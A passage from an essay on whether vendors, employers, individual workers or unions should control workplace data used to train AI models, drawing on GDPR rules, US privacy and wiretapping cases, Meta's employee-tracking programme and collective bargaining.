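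However, Cursor stated on its security page, before the SpaceX purchase, that more than 50% of its users had Privacy Mode on. A user quotes the statement in *Grok-Code-Fast-1 Data Retention/Training Policy (Free Period)*, another thread on the company's forum. If half of all users opt out, the default doesn't seem very powerful.

The figure mixes two groups, however. According to Defra's *Cursor*, guidance from the British government's environment department, business accounts have Privacy Mode on by default and their members can't override it, while people on the Free and Pro plans have to choose. Suppose that 40% of users were on business accounts. The total would then reach 50% if only one in six of the others had switched the mode on. The true shares could be quite different, but the published figure doesn't separate people who objected from people whose business accounts had the mode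 on by default. Cursor's users are also mostly programmers, who are more used to looking through settings than the average claims clerk.

Vendors can reasonably reply that inertia affects opt-in schemes too. Atlassian leaves the sharing of in-app data off by default for Premium customers, and most of them will probably leave it off, but that hardly shows that they all object, since many will never have thought about it. Silence doesn't show refusal any more than it shows consent, and a rule that always required an active yes would lose data that many people would happily have given.

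That is a fair objection to reading opt-in rates as a vote. But it doesn't justify treating silence as consent, since the vendor chose the default and profits when users don't object. GitHub, for example, could instead show each user a screen with two equally prominent buttons and wait for an answer. This would take each user a few seconds and give GitHub a meaningful count of how many agree.

Zed, a rival code editor, went further and wrote into its contract that neither it nor its AI suppliers may use customer data for training unless the customer "explicitly opts-in". This shows that a company can offer an AI code editor without assuming consent by default, but not how much quality Zed gives up by doing so.

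A failure to object means different things depending on who had the chance to object. A Copilot user who does nothing has at least been offered a choice. In a company that uses Jira, an administrator makes the choice for several hundred colleagues, who may not know that the setting exists. Atlassian advises administrators to bring "relevant stakeholders" together before deciding, but nothing obliges them to include the people whose comments and searches Atlassian will learn from.

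### Paying for the off switch

On 12 May 2026, a Premium customer named Cameron Farrier asked on Atlassian's forum whether a company could keep its metadata out of the scheme without buying Enterprise. The only reply in the thread, *Premium customers*, is from another user who was also trying to find out what Atlassian would collect and thought keeping data for seven years was excessive.

On Farrier's question, Atlassian's rules are fairly clear that an organisation can't unless it falls into one of the exempt categories. honicon's *We need to talk about data protection Atlassian*, written by a company that works with Atlassian's products, objects to "data protection as a premium feature". It compares a small law firm that keeps confidential client matters in Jira on a Standard plan with a corporation whose records may be less sensitive. The law firm has to find the setting and turn off in-app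 data, while the corporation's content is excluded automatically because it bought Enterprise.

Atlassian argues that metadata isn't sensitive. It combines metadata across customers, removes information that directly identifies people, and leaves out rare phrases that might point to one organisation. It also promises that the scores and labels reveal nothing about health, location, workforce or finances. This is a reasonable answer for many secrets. A competitor would learn nothing useful from knowing that employees at many companies search for "vacation policy", and couldn't learn anything about a login error from a score of three.

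The defence answers an employer's worries better than a worker's. UC Today's *Atlassian Ties AI Data Collection Controls to Subscription Tier* describes metadata as signals about "how teams work rather than the content they create". That will reassure an employer with a secret product. A help-desk agent may care much less about the product than about a vendor learning how agents phrase things, how complex their pages are and which follow-up questions get a job finished. Atlassian says its uses for long-term data include learning which of these questions and automated workflows "lead to successful completions".

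The defence also seems inconsistent with the Enterprise switch. If metadata is so harmless that small firms don't need an opt-out, it is hard to see why large firms do. Atlassian could answer that large customers have legal departments that insist on control whether or not there is a risk. That may well be true, but it would mean that large customers get the switch because of their bargaining power.

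A vendor could also defend the arrangement on cost. Running AI models is expensive, and a customer who pays nothing might reasonably contribute data instead, as readers of a free newspaper put up with advertisements. Removing one customer's records and retraining models also costs money, so a vendor might do this only for its highest-paying customers. In its *Data contribution FAQs*, Atlassian says the reason for the change is to improve products for all customers, and it makes neither of these arguments.

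The comparison with a free newspaper fits the Free plan, but Standard and Premium customers already pay. The cost of removal doesn't explain the difference either, because Atlassian offers removal and retraining for in-app data on every plan. A more convincing explanation is that common patterns become more useful as more customers contribute, so letting everyone leave would make them less useful. That is a sound commercial reason, but it is a reason to keep customers in even if they object.

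A customer on Premium can pay for Enterprise, move years of records to another company's software, or accept the terms, and businesses often make such choices about their suppliers. But the case for learning by default rested on the claim that anyone who objects can easily say no. Customers on three of Atlassian's four plans can't easily refuse when it comes to metadata, so the vendor has to argue instead that nobody has good grounds for objecting. The help-desk agent can't say no on any plan, because even on Enterprise the administrator controls the opt-out.

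## The view that each worker has rights over the data

Supporters of this view think the insurer and the vendor may agree on any terms for the software, but can't sign away rights that belong to the workers.

In Europe, those rights come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018. Britain kept an amended version after leaving the EU. The regulation covers almost anything a company does with personal data, from storing it to training a model on it.

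### The correction under the GDPR

Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A letter about a burst pipe relates to the policyholder, but the two sentences a clerk rewrote in it may also relate to the clerk, because the EU's Court of Justice reads the definition broadly. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about a trainee accountant's exam, the court held that the candidate's answers were personal data because they reflected the candidate's knowledge and thinking. It added that the examiner's comments were information about the examiner as well as the candidate. A clerk who corrects a draft is doing much the same as an examiner marking a script.

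A correction stored under the clerk's user account is therefore almost certainly the clerk's personal data, and so is a log of how long the clerk hesitated. The GDPR gives rights to the person a record is about, so the insurer's ownership of the letter doesn't matter. If the vendor removes the clerk's name, the record is still personal data only if someone could trace it to the clerk.

The next step is to work out who is responsible. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, according to *Data controller or data processor* by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators. The insurer chose to have AI draft its claims letters, so it is the controller. The vendor is its processor and may handle the data only on the insurer's documented instructions. The developer is a further processor working for the vendor.

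These roles change when a vendor uses the correction for its own model. Under Article 28(10), a processor that "infringes this Regulation by determining the purposes and means of processing" counts as a controller for that processing. Britain has the same rule in the *Controller and processor* chapter of its version of the GDPR. A vendor that trained on the letters against the insurer's instructions would break the law and take on all of a controller's duties, including answering the clerk directly.

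Even if the insurer agrees to the training, the vendor is still a controller for it because it is pursuing its own purpose. The insurer then has to justify handing the data over, and the vendor has to justify using it. The employer's agreement is enough under OpenAI's contract, but it is only one of the things the GDPR requires.

The insurer collected the correction to send a letter. It may allow a new use only if that use is compatible with the original purpose, the clerk consents, or a law provides for it. Article 6(4) lists factors for judging compatibility, including the link between the two purposes, the relationship in which the data arose, the sensitivity of the data, the possible consequences for the person, and any safeguards. Improving the insurer's own letter-writing tool is close to the original purpose. Improving a product for its competitors is further from it, though still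 closer than advertising.

France's regulator, the CNIL, said in 2022 guidance that a processor may reuse data for itself only if the controller has tested whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one and has agreed in writing. The CNIL also expects the people concerned to be told. It suggested that improving a cloud service might pass the test, with safeguards such as anonymisation. An administrator who never opened Atlassian's settings page has presumably not carried out this test.

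Finally, the vendor needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6. Training the vendor's model isn't necessary to carry out the clerk's employment contract, no law requires it, and it isn't needed to protect anyone's life. For a private company, that leaves consent and legitimate interests.

### Why regulators doubt an employee's consent

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Recital 32, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles, rules out silence and pre-ticked boxes as consent. A vendor that trains on users' data by default therefore can't claim that users in Europe who do nothing have consented, which is probably why GitHub relies on legitimate interests there instead.

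Article 7 also requires the company to be able to prove that the person agreed, and to make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. Under the same article, consent is doubtful if a company requires it in exchange for a service that doesn't need the data. Under Recital 43, consent is not a valid basis where there is a clear imbalance between the person and the controller.

Employment is a standard example of such an imbalance. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the EDPB reasoned that employees are unlikely to be able to refuse their employer without fearing that it will count against them, so it considers consent "problematic" as a basis for most data processing at work. Employees can feel this pressure even when the employer makes no threat. If the insurer's claims manager emails forty clerks to ask whether they would mind helping to improve the software, a clerk whose contract is up for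 renewal will probably agree for fear that refusing would hurt their chances.

The EDPB does allow exceptions. In its example, a film crew wants to record in part of an office, and the employer asks the staff who sit there for consent. Anyone who declines gets an equivalent desk elsewhere in the building for the duration. Their consent is valid because refusing has no adverse consequences.

An insurer could ask clerks for consent to share their feedback in a similar way. It could give every clerk the same software whether or not they agreed, let the vendor collect their answers, and arrange never to learn who had refused. Consent would not be freely given if clerks had to accept a screen before they could open a claim.

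An employer in Europe that signs OpenAI's contract may therefore be promising to obtain consents that regulators think it can rarely get. A careful employer will look for a different legal basis. The clerk will then have a right to object, but the employer won't have to ask first.

### Legitimate interests

A company that relies on legitimate interests has to pass a three-part test, which the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) applies to AI models. The company must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not override it.

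The vendor should pass the first part. The interest must be lawful, precisely stated and real rather than speculative, and the EDPB accepts developing a conversational assistant as one example. "Drafting better claims letters" would be precise enough. "Improving our AI" may be too vague, since the EDPB expects detail about the kind of model and its intended use.

Necessity is harder to show, because a vendor that could build an equally good model without personal data has to do so. Vendors can reply that invented claims are too tidy to replace real ones. That argument supports using the pair of sentences, but not the clerk's name or the timing of each keystroke. The vendor could swap the names for fake ones, which the EDPB recommends where the actual details don't matter to the training.

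The last part is a balancing exercise that depends heavily on what people can reasonably expect. The clerk knows that the insurer keeps the letter, but it is much less clear that the clerk expects it to train a product that other insurers will use. The EDPB suggests that regulators consider whether data improves the service only for the person who provided it or changes it for all customers, and whether that person has any direct link with the company. A line in a privacy policy doesn't create an expectation by itself. The clerk also has a financial interest at stake, which the EDPB counts when someone uses a model for work.

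Courts have reached different conclusions. In a 2023 case about Facebook, the Court of Justice didn't rule out product improvement as a legitimate interest, but doubted that it could outweigh users' rights given the scale of Meta's processing and how little users expected it. In May 2025, a higher court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public posts, partly because users had been able to opt out or make their posts private. In a workplace deployment, by contrast, a claims letter was never public and the clerk often can't opt out.

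The EDPB counts an unconditional right to opt out before training starts in a company's favour, because it goes beyond what the law already requires. GitHub's opt-out for individuals comes close to that, but Jira's, which only administrators control, does not. A vendor would have a reasonable case for training on the data if it masked names, used only workers' corrections, told workers plainly what it was doing and let each of them refuse. Its case for using logs of hesitation and mouse movements would be much weaker.

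### What the rights achieve after training

The clerk's main rights are access, objection and erasure. They work much better before a training run than after it.

| Right | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Access (Article 15) | A copy of the clerk's data, its purposes and who received it | The same for any stored records; the weights contain no readable file on the clerk |
| Objection (Article 21) | The company must leave the record out unless it has compelling grounds | Keeps the record out of later runs; usually leaves the finished model as it is |
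| Erasure (Article 17) | Deletes the record, if one of the legal grounds applies | Deletes the stored record; reaches the model only if the company retrains or removes it |

To use the right to object, the clerk has to give grounds relating to their own situation, and the company can continue if it shows compelling grounds that outweigh the clerk's. Simply preferring that the company stop may not be enough, though it would be under an unconditional opt-out.

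ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* calls the right to object "largely theoretical" once data has gone into a trained model, because there is no obvious way to extract one person's contribution. That is roughly true of the model in service. However, developers replace their models often, and a record that someone deletes in June can't be in the data for a model trained from scratch in September. If the September version is a fine-tuned copy of the old one, it inherits whatever the old one learned.

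One safeguard the EDPB proposes is a reasonable interval between collecting data and training on it, so that people can use their rights. Cursor's five-hour updates may leave a programmer less than a working day to find out and object.

Regulators can do more than the clerk. If a company trained a model unlawfully, a regulator may fine it or order it to delete part of the dataset or, in serious cases, the whole dataset or the model. The regulator must keep the order proportionate, considering how much personal data was involved, how serious the breach was and whether retraining would fix it. A regulator is unlikely to make a company delete a model used by millions because some claims letters were in the training data, but it might well make a vendor delete a small model trained only on those letters.

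The insurer also has a reason to care about how its suppliers trained their models. If a model still contains personal data, a company that deploys it should check whether the developer obtained that data lawfully. The company can't easily claim ignorance if a court or regulator has already found a breach.

### The Digital Omnibus

These rules may soon change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, one amendment, Article 88c, would let companies rely on legitimate interests to train and run AI systems, subject to conditions.

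EU member states at first opposed the article, Agence Europe reported in April 2026 under the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. It said they did so although the EU's data-protection bodies had supported the idea, provided it came with safeguards. On 21 October the member states agreed on a negotiating position that restored the article as Article 88bis.

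It is not yet law. Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. Negotiations with the Council can begin only after that. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Parliament's political groups were still far apart in October.

People disagree about how much the article would change. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, points out that many developers already rely on legitimate interests and that the article would settle a legal dispute in their favour. In this reading, the balancing test would remain because it is part of the legal basis the article refers to, and people could object to AI processing whatever basis the company used. The privacy group noyb, led by Max Schrems, calls the article a "digital expropriation" in *AI*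 (2026). It argues that companies' interests would automatically prevail and that the new references to safeguards only repeat existing duties.

Cornelißen's reading seems closer to the text as both describe it, but noyb has a point about practice. A vendor now has to persuade a regulator that training on workers' letters is a legitimate interest at all. With Article 88bis in force, the vendor would no longer have to make that argument, and the dispute would be about whether workers' rights outweigh the vendor's interest. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement from Europe's education unions, objects on behalf of both teachers and students, whose data schools' software could pass on to developers.

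A less noticed change in the Commission's proposal, to the rules on access requests, may matter more to workers. It could let an employer refuse a request made for a purpose other than data protection, such as gathering evidence for an employment dispute. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute that applied the proposed rules to four past cases. In one of them, drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola used access requests to find out how the apps matched, priced and rated them, and in 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered the companies to disclose much of this information. According to the study, the drivers would have had a harder time under the new rules. The member states' version would also make it easier to refuse unfounded or excessive requests, but Cornelißen notes that their announcement left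 open how far this goes.

A clerk who wants to know whether the insurer shared the corrections may well already be in a dispute with the insurer. If a dispute is a reason to refuse a request for access, the right of access will be weakest for the people who most need it.

### California and the other states

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, so the clerk's rights depend on the state. California's Consumer Privacy Act has covered employees since 1 January 2023, when an exemption for them expired. A clerk there can ask a large enough employer what personal information it holds, have it corrected or in some cases deleted, and forbid its sale. The law bars the employer from retaliating. It also counts any exchange for "valuable consideration" as a sale, so the right to forbid a sale might even cover a deal that gives the employer free tokens in return for the data.

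However, California's rules give suppliers more freedom than Europe's. A service provider may use personal information to improve the service it provides, even if the contract doesn't mention this. The regulations give the example of an email marketing firm that studies how people respond to one client's emails and then offers the improved service to everyone. But the firm may not use that client's mailing list for another client. By analogy, a claims-software vendor could probably learn from the clerk's corrections and remain a service provider, whereas under the GDPR it would become a controller.

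Most other states give the clerk no rights over feedback data. Virginia's law, for instance, defines a consumer as someone acting in an individual or household context and expressly excludes people acting in an employment context. Under that law, the clerk has rights over their shopping history but not over the corrections they make at work.

Spirit Airlines, which is in bankruptcy, has been trying to sell its data for $10 million to Google, for example, which wants it for training AI. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) report in *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly* that the data includes staff emails, Microsoft Teams messages, time cards and payroll records, with some employee data going back to 1986. The original agreement addressed consumers' privacy but not employees'.

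After the flight attendants' union objected, Spirit agreed to leave out medical, disability and drug-testing records, and as of October the parties were discussing whether to remove names from the rest. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji aren't neutral, since they are lawyers at EPIC, a privacy organisation that filed a brief supporting the union. But it is hard to dispute their point that the former employees couldn't enforce a promise by Google not to identify anyone in the data, because they are not parties to the contract. In Europe, Google would need a legal basis of its own for using the records, and each former employee could ask what it was.

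### Wiretapping law

Some of the most active American litigation about suppliers learning from workplace data relies on California's Invasion of Privacy Act, a 1967 law that bars outsiders from listening in on a call without the consent of everyone on it. A company that records its own calls is a party to them, but it is harder to say whether its AI supplier counts as an outsider.

Google sells a call-centre system that can talk to callers itself or help a human agent during the call. Misael Ambriz sued Google after calling the customer-service line of Verizon, a phone company that used the system, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss*. In that order, the court dismissed his first complaint but let him amend it. The court allowed the amended case to proceed on 10 February 2025, according to ZwillGen's *Federal Judge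 Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025).

The court applied the capability test. As the law firm Goodwin (2025) explains, a supplier counts as an outsider under this test if it can use the calls for its own benefit, even if it never does. Other courts have treated a supplier as a tool, much like a tape recorder, unless it actually uses the recording for itself.

The evidence that Google could use the data came from its own terms of service, which allowed it to do so under certain conditions. The judge thought it would be "illogical" for Google to reserve a right to do something it couldn't do (quoted in Top Class Actions, 2025). This is awkward for suppliers, because a promise not to train on data "unless the customer agrees" also implies that the supplier could train on it.

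In the later case *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, a customer phoned Domino's to order a pizza and unknowingly spoke to another company's AI assistant. The court adopted the capability test and found the allegations sufficient for the case to continue, partly because the supplier allegedly used calls to improve its own product, according to Squire Patton Boggs (2025).

Since then, defendants have had more success. In January 2026, a federal court in Illinois dismissed *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, though the plaintiff may file again. Holland & Knight (2026) explain that the court distinguished the case from those in which companies intercepted communications for a separate purpose, such as targeted advertising, rather than to provide the service itself. On 23 June 2026, a Californian judge ruled in *Guerra v. Papa John's*, a case against the pizza chain and the technology company Cognizant. Loeb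 & Loeb's *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave* (2026), written for lawyers who defend companies, counts the ruling as a significant win for call centres.

Claims based on the capability test may also fail in federal court, where plaintiffs must show a concrete injury. In *Popa*, a case about software that records website visits, an appeals court held that routine tracking was not enough without something embarrassing, invasive or otherwise private. *The Collapse of Capability Theory* argues that the same reasoning could defeat claims based only on what a supplier might do. That reasoning would be less of a threat to a case like *Taylor*, where the supplier allegedly did use the calls.

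So far callers have brought these cases, not the agents who answer the phones. The statute protects everyone on the line, so an agent could sue too. But an employer can tell its staff that it records their calls and require them to agree as a condition of the job. In Europe, that agreement would probably not be valid consent. Callers also have an incentive to sue that few European workers have, because the Californian law allows $5,000 per violation without proof of loss.

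### Rights that few workers use

Critics of this view doubt that workers will use their rights against an employer. A clerk first has to learn that the vendor trains on corrections, then find the right company to write to, and then object by name. A processor such as OpenAI may redirect the letter to the employer, revealing an objection the clerk hoped to raise discreetly. The Uber and Ola drivers got their data, but they needed a union's help and had to go to an appeal court.

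Defenders reply that most of the GDPR doesn't depend on anyone complaining. The insurer needs a lawful purpose and a legal basis before it shares any corrections, and it has to tell the clerks and keep records showing that it complied. A regulator can investigate and order a company to delete unlawfully used data without waiting for a request. The most serious breaches carry fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An insurer's lawyers will consider that risk before the company turns on data sharing, even in an office where no clerk has heard of Article 21.

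The duty to keep proof also helps workers who do complain. In a related Dutch case, four drivers challenged Uber's decision to deactivate their accounts for suspected fraud. Turki reports that three won because Uber had to show that a human reviewer had meaningfully checked the automated decision, and it couldn't.

This is a good reply, though it relies on regulators having the time to look. It works less well against a different problem, which is that an objection removes only the objector's own data. If one of forty clerks keeps every correction out of training, the vendor still has the other thirty-nine clerks' letters and will build nearly the same model. The objection makes the clerk's privacy safer but does almost nothing to stop the model from learning the job.

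## The view that workers should decide together

If all forty clerks object together, the vendor gets none of their letters. Supporters of collective control therefore want a union or an elected staff council to negotiate whether, and on what terms, workers' feedback may train a model, and to have the power to refuse the employer.

They argue partly that refusing alone is risky. In *Why every click you make at work*, an analysis for the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, a researcher who has studied warehouse and delivery workers argues that most people "cannot afford to be the test case" and that collective channels matter more. Unions also use individual rights. *What do data rights do for workers?* (Dencik, Brand and Murphy, 2024), which draws on interviews with 15 British unions, found that unions see data rights as a way to tackle some of the problems caused by extensive data collection at work.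 But the article also raises doubts about how these rights fit with employment law and unions' other work.

Another argument is that a clerk's records contain other people's work. The clerk may paste in a colleague's note about a burst pipe, or soften a refusal with a phrase the team leader taught everyone. A clerk who agrees to share these records also gives away some of the knowledge of colleagues who haven't been asked.

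If 200 clerks together used up OpenAI's free daily allowance, at about 27 letters each, the insurer would save about $17,000 a year on the highest estimate, or $86 per clerk. That is too little for a clerk to hire a lawyer over, but a union could ask for the whole sum or, more sensibly, for something the clerks want more, such as a promise to keep the records out of their appraisals.

### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

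On 21 April 2026, an AI researcher at Meta told colleagues about the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), a new tool that Meta was installing on its US employees' computers. The tool would record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and take occasional snapshots of the screen. The researcher wrote that all employees could help Meta's models improve "simply by doing their daily work", according to Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026).

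Meta's stated reason was that its models were bad at ordinary tasks such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. The company wanted to build agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, and a spokesperson said they needed real examples of people using computers. The day before, the technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, had told staff that agents would eventually "primarily do the work" while people directed and reviewed them. He wanted the agents to improve by learning from the points where staff had felt the need to step in, so Meta was interested in its employees' corrections as well as their clicks.

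Meta is both the employer and the developer here, so it needed no other company's permission to use the data, and no supplier contract restricted that use. An insurer that uses OpenAI's models, by contrast, can forbid OpenAI to train on its letters. Meta did promise staff that it would use the data only to train models and not to assess their performance.

When an employee asked about opting out, Bosworth replied that there was no way to do so on a work laptop. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* also reports that he told people worried about the tool's access to Gmail that they might prefer not to check personal email at work. Meta did not install the tool in Europe, which Platformer attributes to European privacy law and worker protections.

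On 12 May, about a week before Meta was due to lay off 10% of its workforce, employees left flyers in meeting rooms, on vending machines and on toilet-paper dispensers (Paul, 2026, *Meta employees launch protest against mouse-tracking tech at US offices*). The flyers read "Don't want to work at the Employee Data Extraction Factory?" and pointed to an online petition. Both cited the National Labor Relations Act, the US law that protects employees who organise to improve their working conditions.

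In Britain, where Meta had not installed the tool, some employees began a recruitment drive with United Tech and Allied Workers, part of the Communication Workers Union. One organiser in London changed their display name on Meta's internal platforms to "Union Rep". The organiser told Bansal (2026, *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push*) that colleagues had long accepted the risk of layoffs in return for high pay, but that monitoring and having to train models had changed their minds.

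The British staff had a more direct interest than it first appeared. At the end of May, Paul and Sterling reported for Reuters that MCI covered more than 200 apps and websites. They also reported that Meta had acknowledged in an internal document that the tool would capture emails and direct messages sent to US staff from anywhere in the world. A message from someone in London or Dublin to a colleague in California could therefore end up in the training data even if the sender didn't have the tool on their computer. Meta also told staff that it would separate the data from identifying details, and that it therefore couldn't look up or delete any individual's records.

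Meta responded that MCI focused on how people use computers, not on what was on their screens. An employee who analysed the tool's log files disputed this, finding that the logs included code changes, web addresses and copied text, enough to build "a complete behavioral model of how a knowledge worker does their job". Meta called the conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but would not discuss the specific claims.

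### How far Meta backed down

On 2 June, Meta made some concessions. Staff could now pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and ask for an exemption, and the company had reduced the drain on their batteries, according to Paul (2026), in *Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns*. Remote workers with bandwidth problems were among those who could apply, according to DIGIT. But The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked* points out that Meta did not explain how it would judge the requests. A half-hour pause lets staff check a bank balance without being recorded, but it does little for someone who objects to training the model at all.

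Later that month Meta stopped the collection altogether, after it emerged that private conversations, performance data and transcripts had been open to everyone at the company. The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* describes the exposure. Meta said in a statement, quoted in the University of Georgia's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak*, that it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data.

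By September, more than 1,800 people had signed the petition and MCI was still suspended, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta indicated that taking part would be optional if MCI returned. It had not disclosed whether it had trained any models on the data it had already collected.

The petition deserves most of the credit for the pause button, since Meta announced the change as a response to staff concerns. The suspension came only after the security failure. It is less clear who deserves credit for the promise to make MCI optional, though Meta would have had less reason to offer it if its workers had stayed silent. Meta can take back all of these concessions because it signed no agreement.

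Many employees reasonably feared that they were training their own replacements. Stan (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* that Meta explored cutting some teams by up to 60%, but then called off a second round of layoffs because its agents had underdelivered.

Staff also had reason to ask for more than a promise about appraisals. In July, 26 employees sued Meta, alleging that it chose whom to lay off partly by using keystroke and activity data, and that this counted against people on medical or parental leave. *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026) quotes Meta's reply that people, not AI, made the decisions. Even if the allegation is true, the data could have come from a monitoring system other than MCI. An employee cannot check this, but a union with a right to information might be able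 to.

### What the law lets workers do together

The powers that staff have as a group vary a great deal from country to country.

| | Who acts for the staff | What triggers their rights | Whether they can stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | An elected works council | A technical system that could monitor staff | Yes, until the two sides agree or a conciliation committee decides |
| France | An elected committee, in firms with at least 50 staff | The introduction of new technology | Only until the consultation ends |
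| United States | A union that represents the staff | A change in working conditions | Only until they reach an agreement or a genuine deadlock |
| Britain | A recognised union | Under the statutory procedure, pay, hours and holidays | No, unless an agreement with the employer says so |

The German right is the strongest. Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act gives the works council a say over "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance" of employees, in the law firm Luther's translation. Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?* explains that, under the Federal Labour Court's reading of "designed", a system only has to be suitable for monitoring. In 2018 the court even applied the rule to attendance records in an Excel spreadsheet.

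An insurer's claims software would almost certainly qualify if it stored each clerk's edits under a user name, even if no manager ever looked at them. The insurer would need the works council's agreement before switching it on. The council could then insist that nobody trains a model on the edits, or that the vendor receives only the corrected sentences. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides. However, the court regards this as a right of defence, which helps a council resist or shape what the employer proposes but gives it no claim to a share of the proceeds.

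German judges have also rejected later anonymisation as a defence. In a 2020 case, an employer used cameras to check whether staff were keeping their distance during the pandemic, then sent the images abroad and anonymised them there. The court still found that the employer had breached the works council's rights, according to IOE, the international employers' organisation.

The best-known German decision about generative AI, however, went against the works council. A medical-technology manufacturer let staff use ChatGPT voluntarily, through private accounts and at their own expense (Fingerle and Schubert, 2024). The works council asked for an urgent order to stop this, but the Hamburg Labour Court refused on 16 January 2024. According to Bird & Bird, the court saw no violation of the council's rights because the use was voluntary and through private accounts in a browser.

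This makes sense if the danger is employers monitoring workers, but much less sense if it is developers learning how to do the job from workers' data, because developers can often train on data from private accounts by default. A works council may therefore have the least say over the accounts whose data developers are most free to use.

In France, an employer has to wait for the committee's opinion but doesn't have to follow it. In February 2025, a court in Nanterre ordered a company to suspend several AI tools that it had begun using before the consultation was over. The company called this a pilot, but the court treated it as a launch because employees were already working with the tools.

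Staff lost an earlier case in 2018, when France's highest civil court rejected a request by staff representatives at the bank Crédit Mutuel for an expert study of IBM's Watson, which helped advisers deal with customers' emails. The law then required a major change to working conditions for such a study, and the judges thought the effects on the advisers were minor. Feedback collection may seem equally minor to a clerk, because the clerk's tasks and software stay the same while the important change happens when the developer trains its model.

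### The duty to bargain in America

The law that Meta's protesters cited protects a petition, but it doesn't oblige the employer to negotiate with the people who sign it. For example, more than 600 laid-off employees of Oracle, the software company, signed a letter asking for better severance, and claimed that Oracle had used them to train AI systems before letting them go. According to Bansal, the company told them it would accept only individual letters. They sent those too, but nothing happened.

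An employer with a recognised union has to bargain over wages, hours and working conditions, but not over core decisions about running the business. In 1997 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces this duty, held that Colgate-Palmolive had to bargain over hidden cameras at one of its plants.

A union would compare MCI to those cameras. Meta could reply that choosing what to train its products on is a business decision, much like choosing a supplier. The union seems right about recording the staff, which is plainly a condition of their work, and Meta seems right about training a model on the recordings, which is more like product development. The union may not need to win the argument about training, because a company can't train on keystrokes it never recorded. The insurance clerk's union would be in a worse position, because the claims software has to process the clerk's edits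 to produce the letter. That union can't prevent the recording, so it has to bargain over how the record is used.

The duty to bargain also includes a duty to provide relevant information. The NewsGuild of New York accuses The New York Times of refusing three requests for information about its current, past and planned uses of AI (*NewsGuild of NY, Tech Guild take legal action*, 2026). The union filed an unfair labour practice charge over the refusal, along with two grievances alleging that the paper uses AI to monitor its technical staff. Hoodline (2026) reported that management disagrees with the union's description and plans to respond through the contract's procedure.

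In November 2025 the union at the American news site Politico won an arbitration case about AI-written summaries of live political events and an AI tool that produced reports for subscribers. The union's contract required 60 days' notice of such technology and human oversight of AI in newsgathering, and the arbitrator found that Politico had broken both requirements. The case concerned published material, not training data, but it shows that an arbitrator can enforce a specific clause, such as one that sets a notice period in days.

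### What unions have put in their contracts

Few well-known agreements deal directly with training AI, and most of those that do come from the creative industries. The Writers Guild of America did not win a ban on training after its 2023 strike, but according to the union's summary, it "reserves the right to assert" that training AI on writers' material breaches the agreement or other law. The union can therefore contest the issue later. Without that clause, the studios might have claimed that the writers had given up the point.

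SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, went further in its 2025 video-game agreement. A company needs a performer's consent to make a digital replica of them, and performers can "suspend consent" for new material during a strike. Each performer consents individually, but they can withdraw consent together when doing so hurts the company most. An office worker's right to object under the GDPR is much weaker.

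Under an arrangement with its unions, the French newspaper Le Monde gives journalists a quarter of the revenue from its licensing deals with AI companies, including OpenAI.

The law gives creative work such as scripts, performances and articles some protections that it doesn't give a claims letter. But American screenwriters generally don't own the copyright in the scripts they write for a studio, just as the clerk doesn't own the letter. The writers got their clause because they had stopped work for nearly five months.

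Clauses on surveillance and job losses are much more common, but they restrict training less than they may seem to. The New York Times' technical staff are relying on contract terms about monitoring. The 2024 agreement for film and television crews stops employers from requiring anyone to write AI prompts in a way that displaces a colleague covered by the agreement. Hotel and casino workers in Las Vegas won severance pay of $2,000 per year of service if technology eliminates their jobs. An insurer could keep all these promises and still send a developer every correction its clerks make.

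### Few members, and a pool that crosses companies

Most workers have no union to do any of this for them. Bansal quotes Emily Mazo, a Columbia University researcher, who puts union membership in the private tech industry at just under 6%. In Germany, works councils cover fewer than half of private-sector employees. At Meta, 1,800 signatures amount to about 2% of a workforce of roughly 80,000. However, Meta installed the tool only on US employees' computers, and some of them may have been afraid to sign.

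Winning recognition wouldn't necessarily bring control over data either. British workers can ask an employer to recognise their union and start a legal process if it declines. Fortune (2026) describes Google DeepMind staff, who were campaigning about military uses of AI, giving Google ten working days to respond before they started that process. But the statutory process covers bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, so Meta's London organisers could win recognition and still have no right to negotiate over a training set.

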